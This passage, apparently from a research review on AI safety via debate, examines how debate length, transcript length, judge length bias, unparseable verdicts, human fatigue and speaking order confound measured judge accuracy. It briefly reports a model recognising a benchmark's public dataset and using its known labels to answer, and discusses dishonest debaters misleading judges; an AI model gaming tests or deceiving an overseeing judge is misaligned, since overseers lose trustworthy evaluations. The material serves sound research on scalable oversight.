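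Their round numbers are caps, because a debate stops early if the two sides agree on the level of risk or start repeating themselves. Costs suggest that many did. Raising the cap from one round to two increased the average cost per case by 25%, but raising it from three to four increased it by only 6%, even though a later round should cost more because the models have a longer transcript to read. If few debates reached a fourth round, the small decline came from those few, apart from chance variation between runs.

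Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, attribute a similar decline to repetition. Two models discuss whether someone's behaviour in a short story is socially acceptable in a given country, and if they still disagree at the end, a larger model decides. Final accuracy was 79.7% after one round and 79.5% after five, a difference smaller than the standard error of roughly 0.8 points for about 2,600 stories. The larger model scored 79.2% on its own, so debate added little even at its best.

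The decline was in the accuracy of one debater, Llama-3, which fell from 66.5% after one round to 63.1% after five. Ki and colleagues say this was mainly because Llama-3 got stuck in "dead loops", where the discussion stopped making progress. A loop can make the later rounds useless without any mistake spreading from one step to the next. But loops don't explain the timing very well, since Llama-3's accuracy was lowest, at 61.4%, after only two rounds. Lin and colleagues' rule against repetition would have ended many such loops, so loops are a less likely cause of the decline in their study.

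An additional round also gives a model another chance to think, even if it learns nothing from the other side. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) tested this with a panel of judge models that saw one another's views over several rounds. The panel moved towards unanimity, with 93% of the change coming in the first round. Having the judges reconsider without seeing the others' views reproduced about 80% of the jump. Accuracy barely changed, but every wrong decision became unanimous.

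In the same study, the set of cases changed between rounds. The researchers dropped cases in which they couldn't extract a verdict from a judge's response, and the number of usable cases fell from 600 to 323 and eventually to 291. One judge caused most of the failures, and the pattern held when they removed that judge. Without such a check, a change in accuracy might only reflect which cases were left.

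Accuracy can also rise for several rounds. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 graduate-level science questions. The accuracy of their majority answer improved until about the fourth round and then levelled off. This improvement came from the models revising their own answers. There was no separate judge, so the pilot doesn't show that a longer debate helps an outsider choose between two fixed answers.

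### What changed along with the rounds

The table lists the main differences between the shorter and longer debates in each study. Apart from the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues, which differ in more than length, all the comparisons also changed the amount of text.

| Study | Lengths compared | Result | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | One-turn and two-turn debates | No significant benefit from either | Separate experiments |
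| Khan and colleagues | One to six rounds | Weak judges declined after two rounds; GPT-4-Turbo held steady | More quotes and more speeches selected for persuasiveness |
| Kenton and colleagues | One and three rounds | No significant difference | Instructions to criticise and defend |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Openings only and full debate | Same verdict in 94–99% of cases where debate helped | A chance for the proposer to answer the critic |
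| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | One, two and three turns | Each turn helped the weakened judge; the third didn't help the standard judge | The debaters' training and the last speaker |
| Lin and colleagues | Caps of zero to five rounds | Agreement peaked at three rounds | Which debates continued |
| Ki and colleagues | One to five rounds | Final accuracy nearly flat | The debaters' own answers |
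| *Unanimity Without Persuasion* | Several rounds | Nearly all of the change came in the first | Time to reconsider and the set of usable cases |
| *When Order Matters* | Successive rounds | Accuracy levelled off at about four | The models' own answers |

These results all concern the number of rounds or turns, and none measures the effect of depth. The researchers didn't record how deep the arguments were, so they can't say whether longer debates were also deeper. The programming debates come closest, because later steps in a program often depend on earlier ones. But the judge assessed a complete program with or without the rebuttals, so removing them didn't shorten its chain of steps. Comparing programs with short and long chains would test the effect of depth more directly, although the programs with long chains would probably also address harder problems.

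## Transcript length and language-model judges

A longer debate gives a language-model judge more to read, which could lower its accuracy even if neither debater makes a mistake. Under Khan and colleagues' word limit, a transcript can grow from roughly 400 tokens after one round to 2,400 after six. A decisive quote from the first round is then further from the judge's verdict and surrounded by more quotes and claims, some of them chosen to mislead. A debater may also look stronger just because it writes more than its opponent.

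### Adding text to a fixed task

Sorting existing tasks by length doesn't isolate the effect of length. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn from material in the prompt, found that most models solved about 25–35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of context but only 5–10% of those with more than 32,000. The long tasks may have been harder for other reasons. Adding irrelevant text to the same task is a cleaner test.

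Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the beginning, the question at the end and essays in between. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge, programming and a simple task of adding three variables from a list of 50. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only an exact copy. This tested whether the model could find the information, separately from whether it could use it to solve the problem.

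At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, as it did for the short versions, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell by at least 7% at 30,000 tokens for both Llama and Mistral-7B. Finally, they masked the filler, so the models could attend only to the words in the short version, but with a larger distance between the evidence and the question. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

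| Task | Llama, 3,750 tokens | Llama, 30,000 tokens | Mistral, 3,750 tokens | Mistral, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | −11.0 | −50.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| Mathematics | −1.7 | −19.6 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| General knowledge | −11.3 | −21.1 | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| Programming | −5.5 | −50.0 | −7.3 | −7.9 |

Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the blank space came first and the evidence was right next to the question, so distance isn't the whole explanation either. The older "lost in the middle" finding, that models make poorer use of evidence in the middle of a long input, doesn't cover this case. Repeating the decisive quote at the end of a debate might therefore not restore all of the lost accuracy.

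Even 3,750 tokens is slightly more than a six-round debate under Khan and colleagues' limit. Losses of the size in the table could explain a good part of a weak judge's decline over six rounds. Real text can also lower accuracy more than masked text does. With 3,750 tokens of essays, Mistral's accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.6% to 49.3%.

### Current models at debate length

The larger commercial models that Du and colleagues tested were less sensitive to length. With 7,500 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in mathematics, 2.1 in general knowledge, and none on the other two tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost 11.0 points in programming but gained 7.7 in mathematics. Claude appears to have lost 41.7 points in general knowledge, but the paper reports identical results for Claude on two other tasks, so its figures need checking.

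More recent results suggest that length has little effect on the best judges at this scale. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on LongRewardBench, where each item has a long context and two candidate responses. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length, up to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a much smaller model, scored 78.0% at 4,000 tokens, statistically indistinguishable from the larger judges' scores. At 8,000 tokens, its accuracy fell by about 20 points. The items differed between lengths, so harder items could explain some of this fall, although they evidently weren't much harder for GPT-5.6.

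Older open-weight judges had trouble at shorter lengths. *LongRM* (2025) looked at two kinds of task from the same benchmark, questions about a single document and long-form reasoning. At 4,000 tokens, every model's accuracy was below 50%, no better than guessing.

Frontier models still lose accuracy in contexts much longer than a debate. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, which is more than fifty times the length of a six-round debate. Some, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, lost only 5–15 points between 128,000 and a million.

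Length alone therefore probably does little to reduce a current frontier judge's accuracy in a debate of a few thousand tokens. The evidence is indirect, because these benchmarks start at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and wouldn't show a drop of a few points between 400 and 2,400. Length is also a bigger concern in debate experiments than these frontier-model results suggest, because experimenters often choose weak judges on purpose.

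An experimenter who wants to correct for length has to estimate its effect from the debates themselves, because the effect differs between tasks. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured how the accuracy of four strong judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, varied with the length of the text they assessed. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the six datasets. On a fourth it was highest at a moderate length, and on a fifth some judges did better with longer texts.

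### Preference for longer speeches

Length can also favour one side. While developing their debates, Khan and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a new method produced better arguments or just longer ones. So they ran a tournament on 291 QuALITY questions in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters that wrote more had higher Elo ratings, a measure of skill calculated from wins and losses.

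Some of that advantage may have been deserved, since a 300-word speech has room for more quotes. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research that similarly found that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. It also describes evidence that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

Khan and colleagues responded by filtering speeches by length. They asked for 100-word speeches and rejected any with fewer than 70 or more than 150 words. They generated three candidates for each speech they needed, and if too few passed, they truncated the overlong ones and marked the cut. The filter removes the largest differences in length, but one speech can still be more than twice as long as the reply to it.

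In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated length from content more carefully by expanding 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without changing the content. An unbiased judge should therefore have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer version |
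|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score is a net difference of only six out of 50 pairs, so its preference for brevity may be due to chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much harder to attribute to chance.

Yet a larger study found almost no preference for length, even in some of the same models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human ratings. The correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the answers was below 0.011 for every judge, and was 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B.

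The two results are compatible. MT-Bench answers differ in content as well as length, so a judge has better reasons to choose between them. A preference for length could also go unnoticed if the longer answers were often worse. Soumik's pairs give the judge little except length to go on. A one-sided debate is more like MT-Bench, while a close debate, where the judge can't decide between two plausible arguments, may be more like Soumik's pairs. In a close debate, small differences in length could influence even a judge that passed Norman and colleagues' test.

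A judge's preference for length lowers its accuracy only if dishonest debaters tend to write more, and it changes the shape of the accuracy curve only if its effect varies with the number of rounds. If the dishonest debater writes 120 words per speech and the honest debater writes 100, the gap is 20 words after one round and 120 after six. A judge that responds to the absolute gap will favour the dishonest debater more with each round, while one that responds to the ratio will have the same bias at every length. Reporting each side's word count would at least show whether there was a gap.

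### Verdicts that the software can't read

A program usually extracts the verdict from the judge's response. If the response doesn't follow the required format, the program can't read the verdict and has to use a fallback rule. This rule can change the accuracy curve without any change in the debate or the judge's reasoning.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, identified this problem in their own experiment. Two judge models debated which of two responses was better, with up to three rounds of rebuttal. When the program couldn't read a verdict, it recorded answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose 31.7 points between the first round and the end of the debate. But the program hadn't saved the raw responses or recorded which verdicts it had failed to read. Some of the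 gain could have come from unreadable first-round verdicts that were recorded as A and later replaced with readable ones. Yang and colleagues concluded that they couldn't attribute the improvement to the debate.

An invented example shows how much the fallback rule can matter if unreadable verdicts become more common as transcripts get longer. Suppose the judge's readable verdicts are 80% accurate after any number of rounds, but the share of unreadable verdicts rises from 2% after one round to 20% after six. Suppose also that unreadable verdicts are equally common on easy and hard questions, and that A is the correct answer half the time.

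| Rule for an unreadable verdict | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Record answer A | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Count it as wrong | 78.4% | 64.0% |
| Record A in round one, then keep the previous verdict | 79.4% | 80.0% |

The first two rules create a decline that could be mistaken for compounding. Keeping the previous verdict can hide a real decline, especially if the same debates fail repeatedly. Suppose accuracy falls by two points per round, from 80% in the first round to 70% in the sixth, and half of the debates become unreadable from the third round onwards. Those debates keep their second-round verdicts, which are 78% accurate. Reported accuracy in the sixth round is then 74%, a decline of six points instead of ten. Dropping unreadable debates avoids these errors but can change which questions remain in the sample.

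Nobody seems to have measured how often such failures occur at each debate length. *LongRM* lists wrongly formatted judgments among the ways judges fail on long inputs, so an increase with length is plausible. The way failures are scored can greatly change measured accuracy. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, two models that could read at most 32,000 tokens rejected most of the longest items. Their overall accuracy was about 46% with rejections counted as errors, but 70–74% on the items they answered. Debates are too short to cause rejections of this kind, but formatting failures would distort the results in the same way. Saving every raw response and reporting the share of readable verdicts at each length, as Yang and colleagues recommend, would reveal the problem.

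### Padding, fixed budgets and summaries

The most direct control for length is to add neutral text to short debates until they are as long as the long ones. If accuracy falls as much as it does in the long debates, length alone could explain the decline. However, the judge may recognise the padding as filler and skip it, and the control would then underestimate the effect of length. Models can be good at recognising test material. *LCM* (2026), a study of how models manage long contexts, found that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the public dataset behind one of its tasks and used the known labels to answer. A well-known essay used as padding would be at least as easy to recognise.

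Padding may also favour one side. In their audit of judges, Yang and colleagues added a fixed, innocuous passage to responses and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Padding should therefore go outside the speeches or be equally long on both sides. Irrelevant passages from the same story would be harder to recognise as filler, but someone would have to check that they contained no evidence for or against either answer.

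Another option is to fix the total amount of text and divide it among more rounds. With a budget of 900 words, each speech can have 450 words in a one-round debate, 150 in a three-round debate and 75 in a six-round debate. The transcripts have equal lengths, but a debater with 75 words may have to choose between quoting the story and explaining the quote. Accuracy could fall because the speeches are cramped. The constraint is arithmetical: if T is the total number of words, n the number of rounds and s the length of each speech, then

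T = 2ns

Changing the number of rounds (n) also changes the transcript length (T) or the speech length (s). Testing three and six rounds, each with budgets of 900 and 1,800 words, would show how much accuracy depends on speech length when the number of rounds stays the same.

To limit how much the judge must read as a debate grows, a model can summarize the debate after each round, so that the judge reads only the summary and the latest speeches. The summary could omit a decisive point, such as the detail that refutes a false claim. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) shows a similar loss in grid puzzles, where GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote its notes on how to solve them. The original notes included a step for mirroring the objects inside a frame, which some puzzles required. A later version kept the general procedure almost word for word but had a recolouring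 step in place of the mirroring step. The final version had neither step.

Copying the relevant passages is safer than paraphrasing them. When Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence and then solve the mathematics problems from the recitation alone, its accuracy with 3,750 tokens of essays rose from 49.3% to 71.4%. But the evidence in those problems was a single block of text. In a debate, choosing which quotes matter is a large part of judging, so whoever selects the passages partly judges the debate.

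Judging the same transcript with and without filler is the easiest control to run, because it needs no new debates. The question and the arguments stay the same, so any consistent change in accuracy comes from the filler. Some verdicts will change by chance, and judging the original transcript twice shows how many. The weakness of this control is that real later rounds contain speeches designed to persuade, which may distract a judge much more than neutral filler of the same length.

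A third version would make this comparison more informative. The judge could read the first round alone, the first round with filler added to match the length of a six-round debate, and all six rounds. If accuracy were 75%, 73% and 66%, the filler would account for two of the nine percentage points lost. The other seven would come from what the debaters wrote in the later rounds, which includes misleading quotes and weak replies as well as any mistakes that compounded.

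## Fatigue and attention in human judges

Unlike a language model, which starts each debate fresh, a person who has judged five debates may be tired before the sixth begins. Attention can also fade within a single transcript, so that a judge reads the last round less carefully than the first. Practice may instead make a judge more accurate, for example by making them better at spotting misleading quotes. Each of these effects can change judge accuracy even if the debaters argue equally well at every debate length.

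### Inattentive judges in debate experiments

Michael and colleagues found that judges had missed a clear argument by the honest side in 20% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, compared with 38% of the wrong debate verdicts. Debates were on average only 68% as long as consultancies, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that debates tire judges more.

The difference between the percentages is also misleading. They correspond to about nine of the 154 debates and five of the 96 consultancies, or 6% and 5%, so judges made this kind of mistake about equally often. A judge can only miss an honest argument if somebody makes one. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so if half of the consultants were dishonest, they caused about 19 of the 25 wrong verdicts. That leaves only about six in which there was an honest argument to miss.

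Michael and colleagues suspect that some judges ended debates too early because "the time and effort of judging another round was a cost in itself". But a judge can avoid effort without being tired, and none of the 19 items on their feedback form was about tiredness. Measuring fatigue would require comparing the same judges' verdicts early and late in a session.

One debate transcript shows how hard it is to tell why a judge's attention lapsed. The question was why a spy had sold small arms to two Cubans. The judge leaned against one debater for not mentioning arms, although the debater had quoted a sentence about "a cache of small arms". When the debater protested, the judge apologised: "not sure where I was mentally last week". The judge could have been tired, distracted or in a hurry. The mistake was corrected in the next round, and the judge eventually chose the correct answer.

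Practice is another problem in this experiment. Judges learned the correct answer after each debate, and the group later met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues collected human debates from February 2023 but added consultancies only in June, so judges had months of experience with one format before they judged the other. Debate's lead remained barely significant (p = 0.0487) after an adjustment for differences between judges, but the adjustment didn't account for how much each judge had practiced. If an experimenter started with short debates and added long ones months later, the same problem would make the long debates look better than they should.

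### How quickly attention fades

The vigilance decrement is the decline in performance over time on a monotonous task. Psychologists often study it alongside mind wandering, which they measure by interrupting people and asking what they were thinking about.

Of the studies described here, *Mind wandering during attention performance* is the closest to judging a debate, because it included a reading task. As they read, participants answered 25 questions about whether their minds were on the task, and they reported more off-task thoughts in the second half. The effect was large by the usual conventions (a partial eta squared of 0.24). It was strongest in people with few symptoms of inattention, who reported fewer off-task thoughts than the other participants in the first half but just as many in the second.

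Attention can fade both within a task and over a session. *The effect of transcranial direct current stimulation*, a study whose analysis plan was reviewed before the results were known, found that mind wandering increased within each block of trials and from one block to the next. Recording only a judge's total reading time would therefore mix two effects that call for different remedies.

Mind-wandering may not keep increasing for long. In *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering*, 30 people did a reaction-time task in four blocks. Their minds wandered more in the second block than in the first, but the rate then levelled off. If judges behaved the same way, their accuracy might fall over the first few rounds and then flatten. Error compounding with recovery produces a curve of the same shape.

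These results probably overstate the problem for a single debate. People doing the reaction-time task reported mind wandering about two-thirds of the time, and a dispute over a story should hold a reader's attention better. A six-round debate under Khan and colleagues' word limit also takes only about seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence from a large military sample that linked mind wandering to declining performance over 20 minutes, which is closer to a session of three such debates. Survey researchers have a similar concern about long questionnaires, where people tend to answer later questions faster and with less thought.

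### The parole judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue, the idea that making repeated decisions wears people down, comes from a study of Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who each took two food breaks a day. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision of refusing the request.

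They also included both the number of decisions and the time spent in one analysis to separate their effects. Only the number of decisions predicted the fall, although the two were closely correlated. If the same were true of debates, judging six long debates would be no more tiring than judging six short ones, and fatigue wouldn't distort a comparison between them as long as both appeared equally often at each point in a session.

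The conclusion about fatigue depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that the two were unrelated, because the order depended mainly on when lawyers arrived and the judges didn't know the details of the next case. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this after interviewing people involved in the hearings and examining another 227 decisions. They reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one.

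This ordering can't explain the whole pattern. Even if every prisoner with a lawyer went first, the success rate would fall only from 35% to 15%. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. However, Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't report whether the decline was still as steep.

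Glöckner also objected that the effect was implausibly large. A fall from 65% to 5% is a standardised difference of d = 1.96, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Estimates from a meta-analysis of mental depletion, corrected for publication bias, ranged from −0.10 to 0.25. A later replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found an effect of 0.04, not significantly different from zero. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* goes further and argues that psychologists should dismiss the parole finding because no psychological mechanism could produce an effect this large.

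Glöckner then showed by simulation how the decline could arise without fatigue. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He assumed that a judge has a rough time limit for each session and postpones any case that looks too long to finish. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit, but only 12% of the favourable ones. The last cases before a break would therefore be mostly refusals, even if the judge decided every case on its merits. The simulated decline was about as steep as the real one.

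The simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues' account makes doubtful. Without that assumption, Glöckner got a drop of only about 15%, and only after including two other features of the original data and analysis. The parole study therefore doesn't establish that fatigue caused the decline, but the simulation doesn't rule out an effect of fatigue. The parole study also measured how often judges granted requests, not how often they were right, so we can't use it to estimate how much accuracy a tired debate judge would lose.

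Glöckner's explanation also applies to debate experiments in which judges decide when to take a break. A judge with ten minutes left may start a short debate and save a long one for the next session. Long debates would then get fresher judges and look better than short ones as a result.

### A falling curve without worse arguments

An experimenter might put the long debates last, perhaps to let judges start with something easy. Suppose each judge hears six debates in a session. Suppose also that accuracy is 85% on the first debate and falls by three percentage points with each later one because the judge tires, and that the number of rounds has no effect.

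| Rounds | Position in the session | Accuracy with short debates first | Accuracy in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| 3 | Third and fourth | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 5 | Fifth and sixth | 71.5% | 77.5% |

When short debates come first, accuracy falls by 12 points between one round and five. An experimenter who assumed a constant error rate per round would estimate it at about 3.8% from the one-round and five-round results. That rate predicts 77.3% accuracy at three rounds, almost exactly the 77.5% in the table. The close fit would look like good evidence of compounding, even though the debaters argued equally well throughout.

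A similar decline can occur if some judges see only short debates and others see only long ones. Under Khan and colleagues' limit, a judge needs about seven minutes to read six one-round debates and about 43 minutes to read six debates of six rounds each. If fatigue depends on how much people read, the judges of long debates will be more tired for most of their verdicts.

Within a single transcript, the effect of inattention depends on what the judge needs to remember. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of missing any given round, however long the debate is. If one quote settles the question, the judge misses it 10% of the time in both short and long debates, so the accuracy curve stays flat. If the judge has to follow every round, the chance of doing so falls from 90% in a one-round debate to 53% in a six-round debate. This second case is the lost-judge world described earlier, and it is more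 likely in a debate that descends an argument tree than in a typical debate about a story.

### Remedies and their costs

Randomising the order of short and long debates is the easiest way to stop session fatigue from favouring one length, and it does the same for practice. Judges still get tired, which lowers average accuracy and makes the results noisier. The experimenter should also fix the number of debates in each session and hide the length of the next debate, so that judges can't postpone the long ones.

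Enforced breaks can separate the effects of fatigue and practice, because a break relieves tiredness but shouldn't undo what a judge has learned. If accuracy rises after breaks at randomly chosen times, the judges were probably tired before them. Breaks also make the study longer. The parole judges' breaks averaged 38 minutes in the morning and 57 at lunch, although a debate judge may need much less. Breaks should come between debates, since a judge who stops halfway through one may forget the early rounds.

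Giving each person only one debate removes session fatigue. Carro and colleagues did this to prevent one debate from influencing the verdict on another, and so did Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. The latter study paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus a small bonus for a correct verdict. An experimenter would need about 1,100 judges for each debate length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. At $4.50 each, comparing two lengths would cost nearly $10,000 before bonuses and platform fees. All of the judges would also be beginners, so the results might not apply to experienced ones.

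Giving each judge only one debate doesn't stop their attention from fading during that debate. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to keep judges attentive, which gives a transcript of at most 600 words. That limit is sensible for comparing debate with consultancy, but an experiment on debate length needs some longer transcripts.

Reading times can help identify judges who skip text. Liu and colleagues made participants spend a minimum time on each turn and asked them questions about the story after the verdict. They excluded 31 of 400 participants for failing these questions or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Reading time is easy to log, but a page can be open while the judge is thinking about something else. Exclusions can also distort the curve. If 5% of judges fail the checks in short debates and 20% fail in long ones, the remaining judges of long debates will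 be unusually careful. Experimenters should report exclusions for each length and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

A comprehension check after every round would show where a judge lost track, which a single test at the end can't do. The questions should cover what each side claimed without hinting at which claim matters. These checks lengthen the task, and they might also keep judges more attentive than they would otherwise be. In *Mind wandering on command*, people reported more spontaneous mind wandering after longer intervals without a question about their thoughts. Giving the checks to a random half of the judges would show whether they affect accuracy.

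Judges of a one-round debate could first read sham rounds, such as five rounds of an unrelated debate, to match the reading load of a six-round debate. Questions about the unrelated debate would encourage them to read it properly. If these judges were less accurate than others who read only the one-round debate, reading load would be the likely cause. The extra 1,500 words would take each judge about six minutes, which would cost $1.80 at Liu and colleagues' hourly rate, and would provide no additional verdicts. Sham rounds can make a judge as tired as six real rounds would, but they can't reproduce the difficulty of keeping one argument in mind throughout.

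## Speaking order: first, last and unanswered speeches

Adding a speech to a debate can change who speaks last. If judges favour the last speaker, accuracy rises when the extra speech goes to the honest debater and falls when it goes to the dishonest one, even if neither makes a mistake. Some experiments have found an advantage for the last speaker and others for the first, partly because researchers use "order bias" and "position bias" for several different effects.

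### Four effects of order

Suppose Alice argues that the captain in a story sank his ship on purpose, and Bob argues that it was an accident. Alice speaks first and Bob speaks last. Bob may win because the judge gives more weight to recent text, an effect called recency. He may also win because he ends with a quote in which the first mate blames a faulty pump, and Alice has no turn left to show that the mate was lying. This unanswered quote could mislead even a judge who gave every speech equal weight.

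Alice has a different advantage, because speaking first lets her frame the dispute. If she opens with the captain's debts, the dispute can become one about money, and Bob may spend every speech on the debts and never mention the storm. The labels can also affect the verdict. The judge's instructions may list Alice's answer as A and Bob's as B, and some models favour one letter, or one place in the list, whatever the speeches contain.

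Swapping the letters without changing the speeches measures the effect of labels. Limiting Bob's last speech to material already presented shows how much the new quote contributed. Recency and framing are harder to separate, because moving one side's speeches later moves the other side's earlier, and the experimenter sees only the net effect on the judge.

### GPT-3.5 and the closing side

The clearest evidence for a last-speaker advantage comes from an older model, GPT-3.5. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) asked it to pick the winners of human-written debates from debate.org. The debates had three to five rounds, and audience votes determined the true winner. They sampled equal numbers of debates for each combination of starting side and winning side, so that the closing side did not win more often in the data.

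With Pro labelled A and Con labelled B, GPT-3.5 chose Pro 389 times and Con 253 times when Pro spoke last. When Con spoke last, it chose Pro 215 times and Con 427 times. Overall, it chose the side that spoke last in 64% of debates, although that side had won only half of them. Across the four sets of labels tested, it chose the side that spoke last in 63% to 67% of debates.

The debaters' labels also affected the verdict. When Pro was labelled 1 and Con −1, GPT-3.5 chose Con in 76% of all debates, and in 63% of those where Pro spoke last. It also tended to favour the side the prompt listed second. An experimenter who always gave the honest debater the same label could easily mistake these preferences for good or bad judgment.

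The closing speaker in these debates had both the most recent text and the last unanswered claims, so the result can't show which of the two influenced GPT-3.5. Human audiences may also favor the closing speaker. In the original, unbalanced data, the audience picked the closing side as the winner 67.5% of the time. But Con usually closed and may have won for other reasons, such as having the easier side of the question.

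Liu, Liu and He found a similar closing preference in GPT-4, but warned that later models might behave differently.

### Newer models that favour the first side

Some newer models have the opposite preference. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in each round, then showed judges every debate in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of three small judges that the researchers had given a true general belief about the topic.

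| Judge | Correct side shown first | Correct side shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.8% | 29.3% |

Neither side could answer the other within a round, so the side shown second had no extra information. The gaps must come from the order on the page, or partly from the labels if they moved with the speeches.

For stronger judges, the average over both orders limits how large the gap between them can be. Gemini 3 Flash was right 96% of the time after debates, without any belief supplied by the researchers. If it had scored 100% with one order, it would have scored 92% with the other, so the gap is at most eight points. For GPT-5.2, which averaged 90.4%, the limit is 19 points. These limits may not apply to harder questions, since Gemini had already scored 93% before reading the debates, leaving few close cases that order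 could decide.

A first speaker can also influence the other debaters. In *When Order Matters*, one strong model and two weaker ones answered a question in turn over four rounds and then voted. When the strong model and the weaker ones initially disagreed and the group chose one of their answers, it chose the strong model's 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. Only the first speaker answered before reading anyone else's view. Prompting the strong model to be less agreeable raised its influence by almost ten points when it spoke last, which suggests it had been deferring to the earlier speakers.

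The same paper describes research in which models read a list of independently written views and were influenced more by the later ones. The two results are compatible, because speaking first can change what others go on to say, whereas the views in the list were already written. In a debate with assigned sides, Bob can't adopt Alice's answer, so her influence on him is limited to what they argue about.

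The first speaker's influence may fade during the debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Early in the debate, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the concluding remarks.

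An argument's position in a debate can also affect how well a model assesses it, without making the model favour either side. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of arguments from online debates with those from a formal scoring method. The rankings matched better at some positions than at others, possibly because later arguments come with more context. Worked examples in the prompt reduced this variation.

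### The detective-story study

The largest first-speaker effect in people comes from an experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, which mainly tested whether rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding sway human judges. Two models debated which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story that the judge hadn't read. Each side presented facts that favoured its case, accused its suspect, then rebutted the other side, making six turns in all. The researchers used four stories and wrote 17 debates for each, one without tricks and 16 in which one side used them. Each of the 369 judges read one of the 68 debates.

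Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without tricks, the gap was larger (75% versus 32%).

Each story always had the same speaking order. The correct side spoke first in "Our Quarterback Is Missing" (72% accuracy) and "The Diamond Necklace" (66%), and second in "The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy" (51%) and "The Missing Briefcase" (29%). These figures cover the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed. Speaking first may have helped the correct side, or the first two mysteries may have been easier to solve.

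Liu and colleagues argue that they avoided this problem by having the correct side speak first in half of the stories. But there are only six ways to choose which two of the four stories those are. If order made no difference and the researchers had chosen at random, the correct side would have spoken first in the two easiest stories one time in six. That is the most extreme result four stories can produce. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 treats the judges as independent even though they shared the same four stories.

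Judges also chose the side using tricks 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This difference reflects the same preference for the first speaker in the same four stories, so it isn't separate evidence of an order effect.

The design works much better for its main question, since each trick appeared on both sides of every story. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A second set of debates with the speaking order reversed would test the effect of order just as directly.

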